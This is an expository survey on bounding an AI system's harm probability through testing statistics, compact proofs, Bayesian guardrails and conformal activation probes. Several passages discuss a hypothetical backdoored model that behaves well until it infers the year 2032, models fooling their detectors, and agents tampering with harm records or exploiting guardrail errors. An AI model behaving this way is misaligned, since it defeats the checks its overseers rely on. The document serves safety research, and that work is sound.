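# Probabilistic safety guarantees from model internals: can a system's activations certify its behaviour?

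## The quantity to be bounded, and where testing stops

A probabilistic safety guarantee for a neural network is a claim that, on inputs from a specified source, the network will behave harmfully with probability no greater than some small bound. Developers usually support such a claim by running the network on test inputs and counting the harmful outputs. These tests are not enough when the bound is much smaller than one over the number of tests. Researchers have therefore proposed supplementing them with evidence from the network's internal computations.

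A neural network, written M, is a function built from many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers its layers compute while turning a particular input into an output. For a language model, the input x is a piece of text and the output M(x) is a reply.

Turning "behaves harmfully" into a number takes two more ingredients, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces both. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that has developed much of the theory in this area.) The *input distribution* D states how probable each input is. The *catastrophe detector* C is a function that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The *harm probability* is then

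p = E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D,

where E stands for the average. Because C only ever returns 0 or 1, its average is simply the probability of a 1. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this changes little. As Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, points out, one can count the random bits as part of the input.

So p depends on M, D and C together, and it can change a lot even if the weights stay the same. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored the same replies under three nested definitions of failure. Google's Gemma had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%, and all of those non-refusals count as failures under the two wider definitions but none do under the strictest. C may also miss some real harms, and real inputs may stop resembling D. We assume for now that neither happens,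 since p is hard to determine even then.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a developer draws n inputs independently from D, runs M on each, and sees no failures. If the true harm probability is p, each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a clean run improbable. The convention is to rule out every p under which a clean run had less than a 5% chance, so the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

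p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here, 95% confidence means that a developer who sets limits this way across many evaluations will set them below the true value at most 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Ten thousand clean tests are consistent with a p of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 expected failures over a billion uses. The tests give no evidence that these failures will happen, but they don't rule them out. In general, n clean tests are consistent with up to 3N/n expected failures over N uses, so reducing that figure to one takes three tests for every use the model will ever have. Hilton gives the example of a budget of a billion runs, which would limit p to 3 in a billion if all of them were clean.

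Real testing budgets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The paper stresses that even if test and deployment inputs come from exactly the same distribution, the larger number of queries in deployment can produce failures that testing missed.

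Other fields face the same limit on testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in the early 1990s, concluded that statistical methods could not quantify the reliability of such software without impractical amounts of testing. RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, according to the trade report *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That mileage is three divided by the death rate. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers against reading "no serious adverse effects were seen" as proof of safety, and instead gives 3/n as an upper bound on the rate of such effects when none are seen in n patients.

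For AI test suites the sums are in Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint that claims no new mathematics, only its consequences for how laboratories test. Zero harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited adversarial set, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and a clean run there gives 0.14%, or one in 701. Kaur also turns the question round and calculates how often a model with a given harm probability would pass without a single failure:

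| True harm probability | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Benchmarks still have some value, as Kaur argues. Suppose one hypothesis gives a model a harm probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it half that. A clean run on AdvBench shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of nearly 14. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Tests therefore provide good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones, which is a problem because the harms people most want to exclude are presumably rare.

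When some tests fail, the calculation generalises to the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. With k failures in n tests, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would be just improbable enough to rule that value out, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would be. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formula for language-model evaluations. The interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is often wider than necessary. The usual textbook approximation, a bell curve around the observed rate, shrinks to zero width when k is 0, the case that matters here. With k = 0 and the whole 5% error probability assigned to the upper end, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is again 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

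Kaur works through a real case with failures, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts had a failure, so the rate per response, which is what users would experience, cannot be calculated.

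The share of requests found to produce harmful answers can depend heavily on how many answers are sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). When each model gave its most predictable answer, Olmo-3-7B answered harmfully on 0.3% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B on 1.6%. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 17.9% for Olmo and 74.0% for Llama. Another language model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of requests over that many samples, so some of the rise may be the judge's error. Even so, testing one answer per request cannot distinguish a harmful-answer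 probability of zero from one of a few in 10,000.

All these formulas assume independent draws, but benchmark authors often write prompts in families of paraphrases, which tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur corrects for this using the standard method from survey statistics. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, n prompts carry about as much information as 0.29n independent ones.

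### Searching for failures

Random testing is slow to find rare failures, so developers also search for them deliberately. In *adversarial training*, they look for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it until it behaves well on them, and repeat. ARC describes this in terms of p, as adjusting D to maximize E[C(M(x))] while adjusting M to minimize it. ARC calls this a fine starting point for an alignment plan, but an incomplete one. One gap is that a model smarter than its detector might fool the detector. The other is that nobody knows how to compute the expectation efficiently when catastrophes are rare on D.

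Adversarial training plausibly lowers p, because each round removes failures that someone found, but it doesn't give a value for the p that remains. If the next search finds no failures, the model may have none left or the search may be too weak to find them. The developer also can't use the number of failed attacks as n in 3/n, because attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them from D. In Kaur's extreme case, all the harm lies in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches and deployment almost always reaches. A clean result on the test distribution then places no upper limit on harm in deployment.

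A search that finds nothing can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable, provided someone has measured how well the search distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented figures, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds shift towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match that when the harm it looks for occurs once in a thousand prompts. If the campaign would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To get real figures, a laboratory has to run its campaign against reference models that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost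 never report the campaign's success rate against them. Even with that rate, the developer learns only which of two kinds of model is more likely, and still has no limit on p.

Both approaches fail against a model that behaves well until some rare condition holds. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current year from news articles in its input. It behaves as its developers intended before 2032 and completely differently from then on. Random tests on today's inputs find no failures because p is tiny on those inputs, but p is no longer tiny once the inputs come from 2032 or later. Hilton cares about tiny probabilities mainly because a change in the inputs can make them large.

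An adversarial tester fares little better. He can change the dates on the articles, but the name of the president or a dozen other details may be wrong for 2032, and a capable model can pick up the inconsistency. If he never produces a convincing input, he has no failure to train on. (Cryptography supplies harsher cases, in which computing a trigger's input is infeasible even in principle for any realistic tester.)

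Hilton proposes asking less of the tester, who would need to find only a distribution that contains the triggering input, not the input itself. The tester can randomise any details he doesn't know how to make convincing. Suppose the model checks three details and the tester gives each a hundred possible values, only one of which passes. About one draw in a million then sets off the trigger. Sampling ten thousand inputs would most likely miss it, but a tool that could estimate a probability of one in a million without waiting for the event would detect it, and the developer could train the model to lower that estimate.

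### Looking inside

Such a tool needs information that is not in the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods also use the weights and activations. Hilton concedes, when his audience presses him, that the line between the two is blurry. Some methods he classes as black-box use gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and computing a gradient requires the weights.

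The 2032 model illustrates what white-box access might add. Its weights must encode one computation that tests for the condition and another that acts on the result. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons (single units within a layer), each checking one detail of the input, and works out from the weights that the bad behaviour follows if all three are active at once. The algorithm could thus detect a possible failure before anyone has seen it happen, without identifying text that would activate any of the neurons.

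ARC gives a numerical example in which C flags an output only if three conditions hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of M and D shows that they are independent, so p is the product of their probabilities, or 10^−18. Measuring p directly by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, while measuring the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

This reduction of eleven or twelve orders of magnitude comes entirely from assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the separate measurements would still show each one holding once in a million runs, but p would be 10^−6. ARC says that the example is simplistic and that real networks will call for far more sophisticated structure. But the dependence on an assumption about how events combine is not limited to this example. Butler and Finelli identified a similar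 assumption, that separately programmed versions of a program fail independently, as the key one behind fault-tolerant software, and they judged statistical methods inadequate for that software too. Any method that uses a network's internals to improve on 3/n needs some basis for the stronger bound, so it matters what the method assumes and whether anyone can check it.

Activations can also be used in two different ways, which are easy to confuse. First, a developer can use them to judge a single output. She runs the model on an input, reads its activations (often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained for the purpose), and decides whether to release the reply. Second, she can use weights and activations to bound p, an average over every input that D allows, including the vast majority that nobody will ever run.

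Checking individual outputs and bounding the probability of harm are separate jobs. A probe that monitors the 2032 model this year may correctly pass every reply without showing what the model will do on inputs from 2032. A sound bound of one in a million still permits a thousand failures in a billion uses, and it does not identify them. A developer can connect the two if she knows how often the probe misses a harmful output on D, because the probability that harm gets past the probe is the harm probability times the miss rate. But measuring the miss rate requires examples of harmful outputs, and she may not have any for the harms that matter here.

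## What "guarantee" can mean: proof, confidence bound, Bayesian bound, heuristic estimate

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for several kinds of claim about p, and these claims can be false for different reasons. The most important property of such a claim is *soundness*. A bound is sound if, whenever its stated assumptions hold, the true p never exceeds it, except with any stated probability of error. Soundness alone is of little use, since "p is at most 1" is sound for every model.

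The differences are easiest to see on a network small enough for us to count its errors. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such networks from different random starting points. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. All 64^4 possible inputs (about 16.8 million) are equally likely under D. If C labels a wrong answer 1, then p is the error rate. On average the networks answered 99.92% of inputs correctly, so p is about 0.08%.

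### Four answers to one question

She could give a *proof*, which derives a bound from the weights by valid mathematical steps. The crudest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs and count the errors. It assumes that D and C are as stated, that the deployed network is the one she analysed, and that the computer did its arithmetic correctly. The last assumption takes some work to justify, because the theorems concern exact numbers and computers round. If all three assumptions are true, the bound is certain to hold.

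A *confidence bound* needs far less computation. Suppose she draws 10,000 inputs at random and the network gets 8 wrong. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on p is then about 0.14% at 95% confidence. This assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from D, but it requires no assumptions about the network. The limit falls below the true p in at most 5% of such samples, and she can't tell whether hers is one of them.

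For a *Bayesian bound*, she lists hypotheses about p, gives each a prior weight, updates the weights on her test results, and takes the highest p among the hypotheses that are still plausible. The bound is again sound up to a chosen chance of error if the true hypothesis is on her list and its prior weight is large enough for her cut-off. If the true hypothesis is missing from her list, the bound may be too low, and her data may not reveal the mistake.

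Finally, a *heuristic estimate* is a best guess at p from the network's structure, which treats quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. It is not sound, because the true p may lie above the estimate, and no stated error probability limits how often that happens. An estimate goes wrong when the network contains a relationship nobody has noticed. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* came with a draft by Gabriel Wu of an estimator for this same network, so researchers can try both proof and estimation on it.

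### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Checking every input quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues estimate that for networks that read 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about 2^148 arithmetic operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network works. The team got that knowledge from *mechanistic interpretability*, which reverse-engineers a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

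The networks are one-layer transformers, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models. One part of the network sets how much *attention*, or weight, each input number receives. A second turns the weighted numbers into scores for the 64 possible answers, and a third feeds the last input number directly into those scores. The team found that attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time an input number goes up by one, so the largest number receives most of it. The second part mostly copies whatever receives attention, and the third contributes almost nothing.

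Each of their proofs combines a computation with a mathematical argument. The computation takes a network's weights and returns a number b. The argument, which they need to make only once, shows that for any network with this design, b never exceeds that network's true accuracy. Because the argument is short compared with the computation, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

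Their first shortcut uses only part of the interpretation. For the input 50, 12, 7, 31, the team proved that the network must answer correctly if it does so on simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 31, and fill the other places using only 50, 31 and at most one of 12 and 7. So the computation needs to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. It also assumes the worst about the order in which the numbers appear, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position hardly affects these networks. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so they call this the cubic proof.

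Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and assume that whatever the simplification leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. The paper calls this *pessimal ablation*. The team built 100 variants of these sub-cubic proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks and also restates the proven accuracy as an upper limit on the error rate.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy at least | Error rate at most |
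|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude treatment of the third part | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding a model can tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose we want a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can check only two variables at a time. We could minimise f and g separately and add the results, but the two minima may occur at different values of y. No real input produces that combination, so the bound may be lower than necessary. If g depends mainly on y and hardly on z, we can add g's average over z to f before minimising. Then only the small remainder of g can be minimised at a different y. We have to know that g hardly depends on z for this to help,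 and here that knowledge doubles the proven accuracy.

More faithful interpretations tend to give tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs treat attention as if it followed a single pattern, in which larger numbers receive more attention. These proofs gave tighter bounds for networks that were closer to that pattern. Across all the proofs, however, those that use the most understanding give looser bounds, because they are also the shortest and leave out the most.

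The network's true accuracy is 99.92%, so the proven accuracy bound of 95.31% gives a bound on p of about 4.7%, nearly 60 times too high. A developer could get the same limit at 95% confidence from 63 random tests with no failures, and a network this accurate would pass all 63 about 95% of the time. The proof does remove the remaining 5% chance of error. It also has a much larger advantage over brute force on longer inputs. For 20 numbers, the cubic proof takes under two minutes and certifies 88.4% accuracy on average. But random testing is the fairer comparison, because it doesn't become statistically harder as the number of possible inputs grows, and none of these shortened proofs comes close to certifying the small values of p that testing can't reach.

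The most serious obstacle to proving bounds for larger networks is that small unexplained errors accumulate. The attention part of the network is a product of several matrices. Approximating the whole product by a single pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, and those errors are small too, but the proof must then allow for the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

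For example, if a hundred errors each push an output up or down by one unit, and their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the typical total is about 10. If a proof can't rule out that they all push the same way, it has to allow for a total of 100. Depth makes this worse. If the worst-case error doubles at every layer, it grows about a billionfold over 30 layers, even if the real errors hardly grow. To avoid this, a proof would have to show why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation.

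They present compact proofs mainly as a measure of how well someone understands a network, and they leave open whether the method can scale. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, and it cites follow-up papers by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. By this measure, an explanation is good if it gives a tight bound from a short proof.

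### Choosing the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed the Bayesian bound as a check on an AI system's actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider several theories of the world that fit the data equally well. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. Most of the theories could be wrong about whether an action is dangerous, but the highest harm probability that any of them gives can't be lower than the right theory's.

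Theories differ in plausibility, so the method weights them. A theory τ assigns probabilities to observations and to harm H in a context x, made up of a situation and a proposed action. After data Z are observed, the *posterior* weight of τ is proportional to its prior weight times the probability τ assigned to Z.

Bengio and colleagues' first theorem assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution and a countable set of distinct theories, with a prior weight above zero on the true one. Its bound is the harm probability assigned by the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. After enough observations, the true harm probability is no higher than this bound. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the bound holds yet.

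The second theorem drops the independence assumption and has no waiting period. The developer chooses an acceptable chance of error δ and a cut-off α smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. She ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context,

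P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | x, τ, Z) among the theories kept,

where τ* is the true theory.

Suppose the developer applies this to the network that picks the largest number. She considers three error rates, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and gives each a prior weight of one third. After 100 tests without an error, the posterior weights are about 71%, 29% and 0.002%. With δ at 5%, α must be below 1/60. If she sets α to 0.01, she drops the third hypothesis, and the bound is 1%, the larger of the two remaining error rates.

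The rule of three would give a bound of 3% from the same tests. The Bayesian bound is lower only because she assumed that the error rate was one of three values. If the rate were actually 2%, 100 tests would still produce no errors 13% of the time, and her bound of 1% would be false.

To set α, she also has to know the prior weight of the true theory without knowing which theory that is. This is easy if all the theories have equal weight, but α shrinks as the list grows. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten actions, in which a reward above some threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. One of 1,024 equally weighted vectors determines the rewards, so for δ of 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem gives no protection.

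Across 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward, and allowed nearly all of them when α was close to one, so explosions were frequent. For actions with a true explosion probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. At intermediate values of α, the method performed much like averaging over the theories.

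Caution has one advantage over averaging. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, the two fit the data equally well, so evidence alone can't favour the first. With a small enough α, both will probably stay on the shortlist. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering.

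None of this uses activations. In the three-rate example, any network that passed the same 100 tests would get the same bound, whatever its weights. In Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the hypotheses are about the world in which the system acts. The result bounds the chance of harm from a particular action when the system proposes it, rather than bounding p.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a less technical account, Bengio sees growing computing power as an opportunity. Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, but approximations can converge on them as computation increases, without unlimited data, so safety could improve with the same resources that make AI more capable. The theorems don't strictly apply to an approximation until it has converged, though. Bengio and colleagues expect to use a neural network for the approximation, and their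 open problems include how to correct for its errors and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them.

### Whether proof is attainable

ARC funded the work on compact proofs and shares its aim of understanding a network well enough to verify that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. But in an overview of its research, ARC calls proof "too strict of a standard to be feasible" and proposes heuristic explanations instead. In a heuristic estimate, for example, we may presume that a hundred unexplained errors of size 1 are unrelated and put their total at about 10, whereas in a proof we would have to establish that they are unrelated. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones.

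In its overview, ARC also considers a model that computes something like a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random and whose inputs are infeasible to recover from that output. If the model misbehaves only when the hash takes one particular value, a heuristic estimate can treat the output as random and calculate how often that value should come up, without anyone finding an input that produces it. But the estimate depends on the presumption that the output behaves randomly. ARC also warns that the way people search for explanations could bias their estimates.

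A commenter on the overview objected that nobody has yet shown that heuristic arguments are the right generalisation of proofs like those of Gross and colleagues. ARC called the comment perhaps the best critique of its agenda so far and admitted that its reply did not fully answer the main point. It defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation by arguing that interpretability without one has rarely beaten simple baselines in practical tasks.

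*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a much stricter standard. It calls for every safety-critical AI system to have a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which checks the system against both. The paper rates verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. Level 8 requires a formula for how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked after a finite time, level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The paper classes only these top three levels as giving strong guarantees.

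By that standard a heuristic estimate is not a guarantee, since nothing limits how far the true p may lie above it. That seems the right use of the word. However, Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser than their scale, because it also accepts an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computing resources grow. Such an estimate could be too low when someone relies on it.

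They also use independence, but they require the developer to defend that assumption, whereas ARC presumes independence until an argument shows otherwise. They would multiply the failure rates of redundant components only if the failures are independent, and they suggest that interpretability might allow similar reasoning about the parts of a single network.

The more useful standard depends on what the developer wants to do. Neither a sound bound of 30% on the probability of catastrophic behaviour nor an unsound estimate of one in a billion would justify deployment, but the estimate could still help the developer choose between two models or train one to be safer. ARC says it hopes to select models for which nobody can explain why they would ever behave catastrophically, even hypothetically.

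Critics of formal verification mostly attack the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly get data accurate enough for strong proofs about the real world. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the knowledge that one proposal needs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

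Supporters reply that the approach doesn't require certainty. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can allow some probability of harm, so nobody has to prove a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. But this bound falls quickly for long plans. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound is 37% after a thousand steps.

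A developer can also use a *sound over-approximation*, a simplified model that includes everything the real system might do, so that any safety proof about the model also holds for the system. Such a model is hard to build without including so much that nothing can be proved safe. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, called the claim that useful ones are feasible "risible". Someone also asked in the comments how anyone would build one for human psychology, which a proof that an AI won't manipulate people would seem to need. The narrower proofs of Gross and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they concern only a network's outputs on a stated distribution and need no model of the world, but the network itself is an obstacle for them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge proofs through interpretability as an alternative route, but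 they suspect that a capable system's policy will often be more complex than a model of its environment, just as a strong chess player is more complex than the rules of chess.

There may also be limits that no amount of computing power would remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system of a very general kind has such limits, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. A result like this doesn't show whether a particular network is one of those cases. Developers reach practical limits much sooner. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee if its assumptions hold, but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave.

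Some researchers have therefore turned to the ordinary software around AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on data leaving those systems always hold. It predicts that AI coding tools will greatly reduce the work such proofs take. These proofs don't require access to activations and don't lower p, but they can limit the damage from a harmful output.

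## Activation probes with a guaranteed error rate

A developer can also bound the errors of a monitor that reads a network's activations, without proving or explaining anything about the network. The usual monitor is a *linear probe*, which computes a score from a weighted sum of activations. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, can then set a threshold on that score to limit how often the probe misses a harmful case. Nineteen labelled harmful examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, but guaranteeing one in a million requires about a million examples.

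### Training a probe

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained probes to recognise unsafe *trajectories*, which are records of an AI agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the results. They pass each trajectory through a language model whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer, either at the last word-piece or averaged over all of them. For the model Qwen3-4B this gives a list x of 2,560 numbers. The probe's score is

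s(x) = σ(u · x + c),

where u holds one weight for each activation, c is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts u and c so that trajectories labelled unsafe score high and those labelled safe score low, with a penalty on large weights. Jiao and Anderson chose the layer by comparing probes on data they had kept out of the fitting. The best was layer 22 of 36.

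Nothing ensures that nine out of ten cases scored 0.9 are harmful, even though the score looks like a probability. The developer still has to decide which scores should raise an alarm and work out how often that rule will fail.

### From a score to a bound

Suppose she has 99 harmful cases that she didn't use for training. She scores them and sets her threshold at the fifth-lowest score. She then flags every new case that scores at or above the threshold.

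Now a new harmful case arrives, which makes 100. Assume that the 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probe misses it only if it is among the five lowest, so the probability of a miss is 5%. (Tied scores can only reduce it.)

In general, with n harmful cases and an acceptable miss rate α, she rounds α(n + 1) down to a whole number k and uses the kth lowest score. Then

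P(the probe misses the case, given that it is harmful) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the new case, and it matters when n is small. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), the target was 90%. With 25 calibration cases, a threshold taken directly from the sample achieved only 85%, while the conformal threshold achieved 92%. The difference disappeared at about 200 cases.

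Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from a single distribution. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a system that warns drivers of danger. Moments from the same drive are related, but each can still be exchangeable with calibration examples from randomly chosen drives. On real driving data, the miss rate stayed below the 5% limit and false alarms were rare. Most of the experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples.

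The bound holds however bad the probe is. If its scores were random numbers, the threshold would still miss only 5% of harmful cases, but it would also flag about 95% of harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues made their scores worse, false alarms increased and misses did not. The activations therefore make the bound useful, by separating harmful cases from harmless ones well enough to keep false alarms down, but the bound would be valid without them. For question answering, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) likewise takes its score from internal representations and its guarantee from an otherwise standard conformal construction.

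### An average over thresholds

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have drawn. Her own set may give a threshold that is too high, and each later harmful case then has a more than 5% chance of being missed. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, this happens about 44% of the time. Luo and colleagues think a guarantee for each individual case suits individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision. They think it may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because failures can be correlated. The same concern applies to a developer whose model answers billions of queries using one threshold.

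Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a stronger guarantee by setting thresholds that keep the error rate within a limit with 95% confidence. This requires independent cases and a stricter threshold. With 99 cases, the developer would have to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. The smallest number of cases that gives any usable threshold comes from the formula behind the rule of three, with α in place of p and harmful cases in place of tests. For an α of 5%, this minimum is 59. Gao applies the method to false alarms, using harmless cases, but the formula is the same for misses.

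In experiments in *ConformalGuard* (2026), the false-alarm rate with 100 calibration examples averaged below the 1% target, but it varied so much between draws of those examples that the rate for a single draw could exceed the target. The paper recommends at least 1,000 examples.

Gao also warns against counting repeated readings of one task as separate cases. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps, it will interrupt about 40% of safe tasks.

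### Why the miss rate has a floor

Even the weaker, average guarantee can't go below 1/(n + 1). Under exchangeability, the new harmful case scores lower than all n calibration cases with probability 1/(n + 1). If α is smaller than that, k rounds down to zero, and the only safe rule is to flag everything.

*CORA* (2026), which applies a related method to agents that operate mobile apps, reaches the same limit through a different calculation. Its rule adds up the losses on the n calibration cases, adds 1 to allow for the worst possible loss on the next case, and divides by n + 1. The result is therefore 1/(n + 1) even when all the calibration losses are zero.

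Choosing the threshold at random doesn't help much. Luo and colleagues proved that if a warning system uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of α, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (n + 1)α.

They conjecture that this holds for other systems too. With 100 harmful examples and an α of one in a million, the system must flag at least 99.98% of harmless cases, however good the probe is. To have any chance of avoiding this, the developer needs 999,999 labelled harmful examples for the average guarantee, or about three million for 95% confidence.

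### Predicting what a model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes to predict how a language model would behave before it wrote anything. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and read its activations at the last token of the prompt, at the 18th of 32 layers. The probes predicted which answer the model would reach after reasoning in writing, whether it would decline to answer, whether it would break a required format, and whether its answer would show low confidence. A probe made a prediction only when it was confident, and otherwise the model ran as usual. They aimed for 90% of the probes' predictions to be right.

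How often the probes abstained depended heavily on the task. In over 83% of cases from a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, it made predictions on just over 15%. Its predictions were right more than 90% of the time on both. Predicting errors in JSON was harder. The probe abstained on every case in one of three datasets, and its accuracy on the others fell as low as 84%. For low-confidence answers, probes typically made predictions on only about 4% of cases.

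Ashok and May try to limit wrong predictions about the model's behaviour, which are different from missed harms. If the probe predicts that the model will comply with a malicious request, and it does, the prediction counts as correct. So the error rate can be low even if the model complies with every malicious request.

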